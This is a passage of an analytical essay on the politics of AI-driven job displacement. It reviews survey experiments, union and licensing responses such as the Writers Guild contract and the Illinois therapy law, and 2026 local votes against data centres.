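In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, a sample large enough to detect modest changes. The survey ran in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse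 conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and why, picked any number of nine policies, and chose whether to support one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

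| Answer | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |

In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign something. The pessimistic speech raised the already high demand for intervention but did not make people noticeably more willing to act themselves. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. This is only partly right, because the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced it, but the pessimistic speech, the one an opponent of AI would give, left it about the same.

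People who wanted politicians to "intervene" had no clear idea of what they should do. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and the regulation of big technology companies. Reading anything about AI seems to have made people express support for more policies. The robot tax was an exception, since readers of the pessimistic statement supported it significantly more than readers of the optimistic one.

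The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the change could be due to chance. Battiston and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as similar across the three countries. Among people over 65, the statement raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points and willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7. It had no clear effect on people under 35, who have far more of their working lives ahead of them. The researchers examined many subgroups, so this result needs repeating. But it fits the NAFTA evidence, in which many of the voters who shifted had safe jobs. Older people also vote more reliably than young people.

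Respondents worried about the country but not about themselves, and none of the statements changed how likely they thought they were to lose their own job. Most people already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs before reading anything (66% of the control group did), so there was also little room to alarm them further. An experiment that adds one more warning to hundreds of earlier ones can't show what effect the first few had.

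Haslberger and colleagues, however, describe an earlier experiment in Spain, by Gallego and others, in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. Ladreit mentions a similar result by Wu on limiting companies' use of technology. General warnings probably have a small, unreliable effect on support for restriction.

### Evidence about a person's own work

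People who read that AI threatens millions of jobs can assume that those jobs belong to others. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, made that assumption harder by telling workers about their own occupations. In March and April 2022 they surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. They first asked people how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35%.

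Golin and Rauh then told a random half of the workers the average risk for their occupation, as guessed by people in the same line of work in a 2020 survey. They told some that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people like themselves. The figure was bad news for workers whose own guess had been lower and good news for those whose guess had been higher.

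People who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought wanted higher income taxes and a larger basic income. Those whose risk was 50 to 100 percentage points higher than they had thought raised their preferred average tax rate by 4 percentage points and roughly doubled the basic income they wanted. Probably few people received news that bad, since even workers in food preparation, the most fearful occupational group, put their risk at 47% on average. Workers also responded somewhat more when the number came from people like them, which suggests that a colleague's story may be more persuasive than an economist's forecast.

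In the experiment's control group, workers who saw no risk to their jobs wanted an average income tax below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted about a third, a gap of more than 18 points. Giving people very different information moved their preferred tax rate by only 4 points. Some of them may not have believed the figure they were given, but much of the link that ordinary polls find between fear of automation and support for redistribution probably comes from other differences between fearful and confident people, such as income and education.

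Golin and Rauh also found that bad news made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. They asked mostly about taxes and benefits. Their questions covered a tax on income earned by robots but no ban, staffing rule or other direct limit on machines, so the survey can't show whether the same people would have preferred such limits to compensation.

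Haslberger and colleagues report that in some of Zhang's experiments, telling people the automation risk for their own jobs changed their beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences. One possible reason is that the same information frightens some people and reassures others. Golin and Rauh could detect both reactions because they had recorded each worker's guess about their risk beforehand.

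In *What if you see it?*, Gallego, Anelli and colleagues (2025) recruited about 6,000 workers from 98 AI-exposed occupations in Germany, Italy and the United States. A random group watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video did not present this as good or bad. On average, viewers became more optimistic about what AI would do, but a substantial share felt more threatened.

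Suppose that 100 workers watch such a video, and that 50 become more hopeful, 30 become more afraid and 20 don't change. If each frightened worker becomes 10 points more likely to support an automation tax and each hopeful one 6 points less likely, the effects are:

30 × 10 − 50 × 6 = 0

A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the video had no effect, even though it had shifted the views of 80 of the 100 workers in opposite directions.

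These workers are hard to isolate because viewers who end up afraid may have been anxious already. Comparing them with the whole control group would mix the effect of the video with their temperament. The researchers used principal stratification, which classifies people by how they would react both with and without the video, and compares viewers and non-viewers of the same type. Nobody can both watch and not watch, so the method has to estimate who belongs to which type, and its results depend on assumptions that random assignment alone doesn't guarantee.

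When Gallego (2026) presented the results again in April, she reported that workers whom the video made feel threatened became more supportive of AI regulation, automation taxes and codetermination, which gives employees a say in running their company. Workers whom it made optimistic became less supportive. The summaries give the direction of these changes but not their size, and they differ on redistribution. In the December 2025 summary, threatened workers also wanted more redistribution, but in the April version the effects were concentrated on new policies aimed at technology, not on the traditional welfare state. The increase in support for restriction is the safer finding because it appears in both versions.

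Threatened workers, who had just watched a machine do their work, also wanted more protection from foreign trade and felt warmer towards what the researchers call "backlash" parties. This looks like the misattribution that followed industrial robots, except that these workers wanted limits on the machine as well. They may simply want every kind of protection, and a party that offers only one kind might still win their votes.

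In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for office tasks were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than those who worked without it to see AI as a serious threat or to want government limits on it. Among non-graduates, though, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone better with technology, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. The groups are small and this is one comparison among several, but it suggests that trying AI can make people fear more skilled colleagues without making them fear the software. They would then have more reason to ask for training than for a ban.

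People's knowledge of technology may also affect how they respond to a warning. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about technology's effect on either repetitive or white-collar work. They expected readers to favour regulation, especially if the news concerned their own kind of job. On average the news had only a modest effect, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly in the expected way. A programmer, unlike someone who has never used AI, can judge for herself whether a claim about it is plausible.

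General forecasts therefore change policy views little, while evidence about a person's own tasks changes them more. Most of the evidence for the effect of personal information comes from two studies, Golin and Rauh's and the video experiment, and their results differ on whether people then demand money or limits on AI. These findings also don't predict a mass movement, because each time researchers showed workers what AI could do, more of them seem to have been reassured than alarmed.

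### Which remedies people prefer

The policies people want also depend on who they think will gain from AI. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and grouped them by their answers about who AI would help and hurt. They report that a significant part of the public expects AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These beliefs predicted a preference for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and they already followed party lines.

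Magistro calls people who expect AI to replace workers "substituters" and those who expect it to improve workers' skills "complementers", according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*. Substituters tend to favour robot taxes and immigration restrictions, while complementers tend to favour training, education and social insurance. The substituters' preferences are close to what threatened workers wanted after watching the ChatGPT videos. Magistro says that substituters lean conservative and complementers lean liberal. This fits poorly with the pattern in American state legislatures, where Democrats want more intervention on AI at work than Republicans do. She also says that attitudes are very malleable, so party leaders may yet change their voters' views.

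Despite this division, supporters of every party in both countries ranked retraining first, stronger regulatory oversight second and larger safety nets third. Retraining is popular partly because it is vague. Magistro points out that it can mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI doesn't affect, and an enthusiast and an opponent could each vote for their own version. People can also support retraining without having to do any themselves. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news raised support for state-funded adult training but not workers' intention to take any. Haslberger and colleagues found that after people used ChatGPT, their support for state training rose more than their support for unemployment benefits or guaranteed jobs. Voters seem to like retraining as something the government should offer to others, much as Congress did in 1962.

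In a related study, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 respondents, again Americans and Canadians. Respondents saw invented scenarios in which companies adopted generative AI or offshored work, with effects on jobs and prices that varied at random, so the researchers could work out which features swayed them. Respondents cared about prices at least as much as about jobs. They also preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most strongly.

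If this holds outside a survey, cheaper services could make people much more tolerant of layoffs, and higher prices could create opposition even without layoffs, as with rising electricity bills near data centres. The preference for AI over offshoring could hurt a candidate who wants to run against AI as others ran against NAFTA. Battiston and colleagues cite another experiment by Borwein's team, in which promises to protect workers won a candidate less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring or immigration.

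Support for regulation in general is much broader than any of this suggests. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Average support for regulating AI was strong in every country. When people chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, they picked proposals that put safety ahead of innovation about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time. The difference was clear in six of the countries, though smaller in India, and in China it could have been due to chance.

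In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, occupation made no measurable difference to support for regulation, which they take as a sign that concern about job losses is widely shared. It seems at least as likely that people in different occupations agreed for different reasons, because the question asked whether "AI requires regulation" and the survey also covered policing and war. A plumber could agree because of autonomous weapons and a translator because of her income. Majority support on such a broad question is therefore weak evidence of who would support a particular limit on AI at work. In the part of the survey about workplaces, people had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies, although they preferred government rules for policing and war. The majority for regulating AI does not seem to reflect a demand for the state to protect jobs.

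People who know more about AI were more supportive of regulation, which matches Heinrich and Witko's result. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others. Many of the people most exposed to AI at work belong to that group, though they may not see themselves as likely losers.

Compensation gets little support in most of these studies. Lall found that exposed workers in Western Europe want less redistribution than others. Jacobs asked workers in four countries how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs voluntarily. Most would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it, which suggests that money may not satisfy everybody. The share who would stay was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers, and it was similar for high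 and low earners.

Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued the work itself, 23% the company of others and 17% the recognition it brought. Those who valued the work itself were the most likely to refuse any offer. A basic income would compensate them only for their lost wages, so they have a reason to prefer rules that preserve their jobs.

Two of Jacobs's other results suggest the opposite. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for a typical difference in expectations. The workers most interested in recognition would leave for the least, a median of 60% of their salary, apparently because many planned to start a business or find another job. Expecting displacement may make people more willing to settle for compensation. But Jacobs can't tell whether the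 expectation makes workers ask for less or whether pessimistic people both expect less and ask for less. The choice he offered is also a pleasant one, because a worker who can take the money or keep her job has more control than one whose employer has already decided.

### From survey answers to political pressure

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or roughly 340 people, signed it on Change.org. Part of this gap arose because the polling company allowed the petition link only at the end of the survey, when people wanted to be finished. Even so, the result is a rare measure of how often people act on what they say they will do. Signing a petition is also one of the easiest political acts, far easier than joining a union or striking.

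Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same signing rate across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. That seems far too high, because their respondents had just completed a survey about AI. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether a warning led anyone to sign.

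The effects of the statements did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, their answers on policy did not depend on which statement they had read. This may be because one short text is a weak treatment, or because Germany's government had fallen and Trump had won an election in the meantime. Outside the experiment, people hear warnings repeatedly and from many sources, and nobody has tested whether repetition strengthens their effect or makes people used to them.

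Careless respondents may also have diluted the results. The reported effects of the statements were about twice as large among people who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about what they had read. Careful readers may be unusual in other ways, but they may also be more like workers whose own employer has just announced a plan to use AI.

The experiments also leave out most of what made a trade agreement a national dispute in 1993. Participants did not read attacks on a named company, had no vote in Congress to influence, and did not belong to an organisation that asked them to act. Some of these can change opinions. Golin and Rauh mention a 2021 experiment by Jeffrey in which presenting automation as a question of fairness raised support for redistribution. A campaign that accuses an employer of cheating its staff might therefore have more effect than a forecast about 2030.

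Finally, these experiments were run before many workers had seen an AI agent, which carries out a long series of steps by itself. Golin and Rauh did their fieldwork before ChatGPT existed, and the surveys by Menon and Zhang and by Battiston and colleagues took place in 2024. More recently, a team at the University of Cagliari registered *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market* (2025), an experiment on how different descriptions of AI affect workers' views of welfare, with an end date of May 2026. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to measure support for regulating AI, promoting AI and redistribution.

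The most informative test would be to repeat the video experiment with an agent. A paralegal who watches ChatGPT draft one contract clause may expect her work to get easier. If she watches an agent handle a whole case file, from the client's first email to the finished contract, she might fear for her job instead. The average viewer in the earlier experiment became more hopeful. If the agent video made the average viewer more afraid, support for restriction should rise among exposed workers who have not lost anything yet, as the early forecast requires.

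## Which exposed workers can organise, and where they vote

A paralegal who watches an AI agent handle a whole case file may come to want limits on the technology. To get them, she needs a vote that could affect an election, an organisation that will bargain or lobby for her, or a law that already keeps others out of her work. Americans whose jobs are exposed to AI differ widely in how much of this influence and protection they have, and those who would suffer most from losing a job tend to have the least.

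### Why the most exposed places vote Democratic

Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, compared each county's exposure with its vote in the 2024 presidential election. They estimated each occupation's exposure from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, counting tasks that Claude does almost alone twice as heavily as tasks that people do with its help. They then weighted each occupation by its share of local jobs. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic, compared with fewer than one in five counties nationwide. These 62 counties hold three-quarters of the hundred counties' population.

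Most of the pattern comes from occupational sorting. Programming, marketing and research jobs usually require a degree and cluster in large cities, where people voted Democratic before chatbots existed. AI could therefore be concentrated in Democratic counties without having changed anyone's vote. The same sorting appears among individuals. According to *The Politics of AI*, Democrats use AI in 16% more of their work activities than Republicans do, mainly because of their education and jobs.

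County figures also can't show how exposed workers vote. In a county with 100,000 voters, where Democrats win 60% of the vote and 17% of voters do exposed work, all 17,000 exposed voters could be Republicans, though that is unlikely given who does these jobs.

Exposure varies less between states than between the listed counties. Between 13% and 17% of workers are exposed in Massachusetts, New York, California and the District of Columbia, compared with 10% to 11% in Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia rank in the top 15 for exposure, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin rank in the middle, and Nevada ranks last in the country.

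A programmer in San Francisco therefore has her best chance of influence in Democratic primaries and state politics, because Democrats control the legislature that would write California's rules on AI at work.

### The Wired Belt

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, expects much more from these workers. He calls the places where they live the Wired Belt, after the Rust Belt, the declining industrial region that helped elect Trump in 2016. His research centre, Digital Planet, projects in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) that AI could displace 9.3 million Americans within two to five years. Writers would lose 57% of their jobs and computer programmers 55%. Silicon Valley would lose 9.9% of its jobs, the largest share of any region, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk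 Index*.

In the Financial Times' *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*, Chakravorti argues that factory workers hurt by trade were harmed both by losing their jobs and by going unnoticed. They had no professional networks and little experience of the media. A laid-off journalist in suburban Atlanta has a professional network and media experience, and could start a newsletter, check what candidates have promised and rally her former colleagues.

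Many such workers also live in suburbs that decide presidential elections, such as Bucks County in Pennsylvania and Maricopa County in Arizona. Trump won Wisconsin by roughly 29,000 votes in 2024, so about 15,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result there. Chakravorti told Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, that the threat of job loss should be enough to make people act "if they begin to start connecting the dots". His argument is a version of the forecast that opposition will form before jobs are lost. Similarly, a 2017 article in The Conversation, published well before ChatGPT, predicted that displaced professionals would succeed where the Luddites had failed, because they know influential people and organise well.

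The seven swing states of 2024 have slightly fewer vulnerable jobs than their population would suggest, which weakens the electoral part of the argument. Chakravorti notes that seven swing states contain one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs, but the 2024 swing states have about 18% of the country's population. Exposed workers could still decide a close state, as could almost any other group of 15,000 people.

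The job-loss projection also rests on some bold assumptions. Digital Planet's researchers started from how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot now, and assumed that AI has already automated 25% of the most vulnerable tasks. They then moved every task the same distance along an S-shaped curve, so a task that is 1% automated today rises to 60%, and one that is 10% automated rises to 94%. They converted these percentages into lost jobs using the relationship between tasks and employment in past decades. The researchers chose the distance along the curve themselves and had no rule for converting it into years, so the calculation doesn't establish that the losses will come in two to five years. Their estimates range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million lost jobs and leave out any new jobs that AI creates.

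*The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) reports that unemployment among technology workers was 3.8% in April 2026, below the national rate of 4.3%. Angelo also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says cheap Chinese parts helped American manufacturers raise their real output by 50% between 2001 and 2024 and expects AI to do something similar for other businesses. He may be right about output, but factory towns turned against trade during those same years.

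There is a little evidence that workers in the Wired Belt are already reacting politically. Fortune (2026) interpreted the New York primary in June as a revolt by anxious professionals who were tired of hearing about retraining. But New York is one of the most expensive places in the country as well as one of the most exposed, so it is hard to tell from one primary whether voters feared AI or were angry about rent. Digital Planet found that the states with the most jobs at risk legislate on AI four times as much as the safest states. Early pressure from workers could explain this, but so could the fact that most of the high-risk states are Democratic and readier to regulate business in general. In December 2025, the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge their laws.

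The most serious objection is that workers who can write a good newsletter may not be able to collect dues, hire lobbyists or keep several thousand people on strike. A professional's articulate complaint may reach more readers than a machinist's, but employers can ignore both if neither worker can stop work or block a law.

### Who could cope with losing a job

The professionals in the Wired Belt are also, on average, the exposed workers best able to find another job. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) looked at the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations. They scored each occupation for adaptive capacity, based on workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other growing jobs, their age, and how densely populated their area is. Age matters a good deal. After the Great Recession,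 displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find a new job than those aged 35 to 44.

Of the 37.1 million, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development, law and financial management. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. About 86% of these are women, mostly in clerical work. The group's largest occupations include office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (almost a million).

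These vulnerable workers mostly don't live in the Wired Belt. Their share of local jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals, especially in the Midwest and the Mountain West. Nevada has the lowest exposure of any state, but its capital, Carson City, has one of the larger shares of vulnerable workers. So do Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, both in solidly Republican states. A Democratic campaign aimed at programmers in Seattle could miss most of the people who would be hurt worst.

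An occupation's score hides large differences between people. More importantly, Manning and colleagues warn that their evidence comes mainly from local layoffs, in which one group lost its jobs while related occupations kept hiring. If AI displaces programmers, analysts and designers together, a programmer's skills will transfer to jobs that are also disappearing, and many of her contacts will also be looking for work. The 26.5 million figure is therefore a better guide if displacement is slow.

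Clerical workers have little collective power. Only 8.7% of people in office and administrative jobs belonged to a union in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). At that rate, about 530,000 of the 6.1 million would be members. A medical practice may employ only two receptionists, who rarely meet those at other practices. Clerical workers also have small savings, so they could not afford a long strike, and a manager could replace them quickly. Brookings pointed out in 2024 that legal secretaries and HR assistants had nothing like Fight for 15, the campaign that changed the American debate about the minimum wage. As Olson's theory predicts, a group this large and scattered will struggle to organise from scratch.

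Professionals are often even less unionised. Brookings described a "great mismatch" between the industries AI affects most and those where workers have unions. The Tufts projections and the official union figures together show this pattern, although they define government slightly differently.

| Industry | Projected share of jobs lost to AI | Workers in a union, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 18% | 6.6% |
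| Finance and insurance | 17% | 1.0% |
| Professional and technical services | 16% | 1.3% |
| Government | 8% | 32.9% |
| Construction | 3% | 11.1% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 2% | 13.6% |

American law makes it harder for professionals to close this gap. Employees who supervise others have no federal right to organise, and the law defines "supervisor" vaguely, according to the CHRO Association's *AI, Economic Turmoil Could Pave the Way for Union Gains* (2025). The association, which represents heads of human resources, still expects fear of AI to help unions recruit office workers, and notes that unions have recently gained ground in finance and technology.

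Professionals may also have less reason to organise, since people who can easily find another job don't need to fight for the one they have. This is less true of the young. AI has probably done the most damage so far to entry-level hiring, but only 4.7% of workers aged 16 to 24 belong to a union, and graduates who haven't been hired have no workplace in which to join one.

### Who expects to lose

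People act on what they think will happen to them, which often differs from what researchers calculate. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked a representative sample of British workers about their own prospects. About 24% expected to lose from AI, 10% expected to gain, and about two-thirds expected neither. With computers, by contrast, gainers in Britain far outnumbered losers.

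People's expectations of gaining or losing from AI correlated with expert measures of their occupation's exposure, but also varied with education, gender, age and employment sector. Two people in the same occupation can therefore disagree about whether AI threatens them. Expected winners and losers supported redistribution about equally, but differed over immigration and over investment in education and training. A party that offered only higher benefits would not divide the two groups, so compensation may be easier to pass into law but less useful for winning over people who fear AI.

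Researchers disagree about whether using AI reduces people's fear of losing their jobs. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* reports that older people and those who don't use generative AI are more likely to see it as a threat to their jobs, while frequent users are more likely to see it as an opportunity. Among professionals and managers, 41% called it an opportunity. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that fear of losing a job rises with weekly hours of AI use. The fear was concentrated among people who use AI for the main part of their job, such as programming, rather than for drafting text.

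Both findings could be true. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy emails saves time and keeps the work she is paid for, while a programmer who hands whole features to AI learns how much of the job it can do. If that is right, fear will spread through a profession as its members start giving their central tasks to AI. Hartley and colleagues say workers form these beliefs well before any job loss, which fits the early forecast.

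Professionals who fear AI may still want different things. Jacobs found that fear of AI relates to politics differently among workers who value their job mainly for the pay than among those who value it for other reasons, and that this difference was larger among white-collar and high-income workers. In an August 2026 survey for *AI at Work* (2026), a project of the American advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos, 51% of workers said that AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives. Resentment about who profits could unite people who disagree about whether their own jobs are at risk, but it leads more naturally to support for taxes than for bans.

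### Unions that can stop work

Workers can restrict AI without persuading a national majority if their strikes are expensive, their work requires a licence, or their employer is a government.

The best-known example is the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. Its members went on strike for five months in 2023, partly because they feared that studios would use ChatGPT to replace them. The contract they ratified that October was the first collective agreement with far-reaching rules on generative AI, according to Brookings. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, or reduce a writer's credit and pay by treating AI output as source material. Writers can use AI if the studio agrees. Two months later, actors won a contract that requires studios to get their consent and pay them for digital copies of them.

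The writers acted when ChatGPT was less than a year old, before AI had displaced many of them. They were defending their control over how studios would introduce AI, so their contract sets conditions on its use instead of banning it. The contract could not make studios commission more programmes, and television writing jobs fell sharply the following season for reasons mostly unrelated to AI.

Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers, generative AI, and the future of work* calls the contract a blueprint for other unions, but one that few can copy because the most exposed industries have so few union members. However, union membership is a crude measure of bargaining power. Only 11% of employees in film and sound recording belong to a union, yet the guild had power because it controlled an essential step, writing the scripts that the major studios need.

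Dockworkers also control such a step. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. In February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract that bans fully automated terminals and sets conditions for semi-automated equipment. The contract came before the machines it covers, but the union was acting on experience as well as forecasts. Shipping containers had arrived before such terms were in place and eliminated most of the older dock jobs.

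Strikes are much less useful to truck drivers, because a company that starts out with driverless trucks has no drivers to strike. The Teamsters therefore turned to legislators. In 2023 both houses of California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 316 by large majorities, which would have required a trained person aboard every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that state regulators already had the authority they needed, and vetoed a similar bill a year later. California did not yet allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks on public roads, so the union was acting well before any job loss.

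The writers had good reason to strike early, because a studio that could get acceptable scripts from AI would not have waited five months for them to return.

### Professions that need a licence

Existing law already restricts who can do the work of a licensed profession. The bans on practising medicine or law without a licence were written to stop unqualified people, but they can also apply to software. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have a chatbot tell a defendant what to say in traffic court, after its founder said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. Lawyers did not need a new law to stop him, so it was companies that had to ask for the rules to change.

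Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The state's association of social workers supported the bill. Illinois had a shortage of therapists, so the law came before job losses. Legislators justified it by the danger that chatbots pose to vulnerable patients, a real concern that also gave therapists allies that dockworkers don't have.

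The Illinois law lets therapists use AI for administrative work, and other licensed professions will probably ask for similar rules. They want to keep unlicensed software away from clients while using AI themselves to see more clients. Such rules protect licence-holders better than their staff. A law firm can obey every rule on legal practice and still employ half as many paralegals and junior associates, so a profession's leaders and its beginners may want different rules.

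### Workers whose employer is a government

Public employees have the strongest unions in the country, and about a third of them are union members. Many cannot legally strike, but they can vote for the elected officials who employ them and help with those officials' campaigns. Education is the main field with both substantial exposure to AI and strong unions.

New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, shows what this can achieve. It makes state agencies disclose the automated systems they use to make decisions, and forbids them to use AI in ways that dismiss state workers, cut their hours or transfer their existing duties to a machine. No wave of AI layoffs had hit New York's agencies when she signed it. The job protections were part of a transparency law that most voters would have had no reason to oppose.

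The Act protects clerks at state agencies but not those who do the same job at insurance companies. Since vulnerable clerical workers are concentrated in state capitals and college towns, many probably work for a government or a public university. But several of those places are in states where public unions are weak. Even in New York, the law will be hard to enforce when agencies leave posts empty after clerks retire, and a legislature short of money could change it.

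### Who is likely to ask for what, and when

In most of these cases workers acted before they had lost jobs to AI, which supports the early forecast for groups that were already organised. The cases are much weaker evidence about everyone else. They are easy to find because they ended in a contract, a law or a veto, while translators and customer-service agents have left few such records. Not all organised workers oppose AI. Arnet (2026) notes in *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?* that the electricians' union still campaigns against moratoria on data centres.

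The demands and dates in the table are judgements based on this evidence.

| Group | Exposure to AI | Organisation | Likely demand | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers, actors | High | Strong; strikes stop production | Consent, credit and pay; limits on replacement | Before losses, whenever contracts expire |
| Dockworkers | Low for chatbots, higher for automated equipment | Strong; strikes close ports | Bans on full automation, staffing rules | Before new machines arrive |
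| Truck drivers | Low now, high if driverless trucks spread | Moderate; strikes don't affect driverless firms | A human in every vehicle | Before losses, through state legislatures |
| Doctors, lawyers, therapists | High for lawyers, mixed for the others | Strong; licences and professional associations | Keep AI under licensed control, use it freely themselves | Already in force; disputes when companies seek exemptions |
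| Public employees, including teachers | Moderate | Strong; about a third in unions | No layoffs or lost hours because of AI | Before losses, when agencies buy systems |
| Programmers, analysts, finance staff | High | Weak, but with money and media skills | Divided between faster adoption, taxes on owners and limits | After colleagues visibly lose work |
| Clerical workers in private firms | High | Weak, with small savings | Income support, retraining, job protection | Late, unless a party or union recruits them |
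| New graduates | High | Very weak | Entry-level jobs, taxes on AI companies | Early, but through elections and primaries |
| Building trades | Low | Moderate to strong | Faster data-centre construction with union labour | Already, while contracts last |

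## What voters, unions, parties and companies did by December 2026

AI became an election issue in the United States in 2025 and 2026, while unemployment was low and few people could say they had lost a job to AI. These years were therefore the first direct test of whether opposition to AI develops only after job losses. The result is hard to interpret because Americans voted mostly on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and people can object to those without thinking about their own jobs.

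### The votes on data centres

In November 2025 Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, suggested that data centres, an issue in these races, could become unexpectedly important in 2026.

Five months later, residents began to vote directly on data centres. Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb with a data-centre project that President Trump supports, voted about two to one to restrict future projects. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, reported that campaigners elsewhere could copy the referendum. In June, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centres permanently by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers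 in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Opposition to data centres also affected primaries. In Michigan in August, at least 14 candidates across both parties who opposed data centres beat rivals who favoured them, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. In Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000 people facing a $6 billion project, a Republican who had criticised how officials communicated about it won a county seat against several Republicans with no recorded position. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* describes volunteers there driving neighbours to the polls. But Kansas Republicans nominated Ty Masterson for governor despite attacks on him over tax incentives for data centres.

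On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures affecting data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described them all as restrictions, but *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial developments, including data centres.

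The data centre measures varied widely in strength. Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Granville and Piqua in Ohio banned all data centres, while Conneaut and Defiance banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Several of the Illinois questions were advisory. One Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million, not just data centres.

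These places were not a random sample, because measures usually reach the ballot where a company has proposed a project or opponents are already organised. But polls found similar opinions elsewhere. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In an October Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

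The votes could slow the growth of AI. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned new data-centre capacity in the United States (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

### Whether AI decided the midterms

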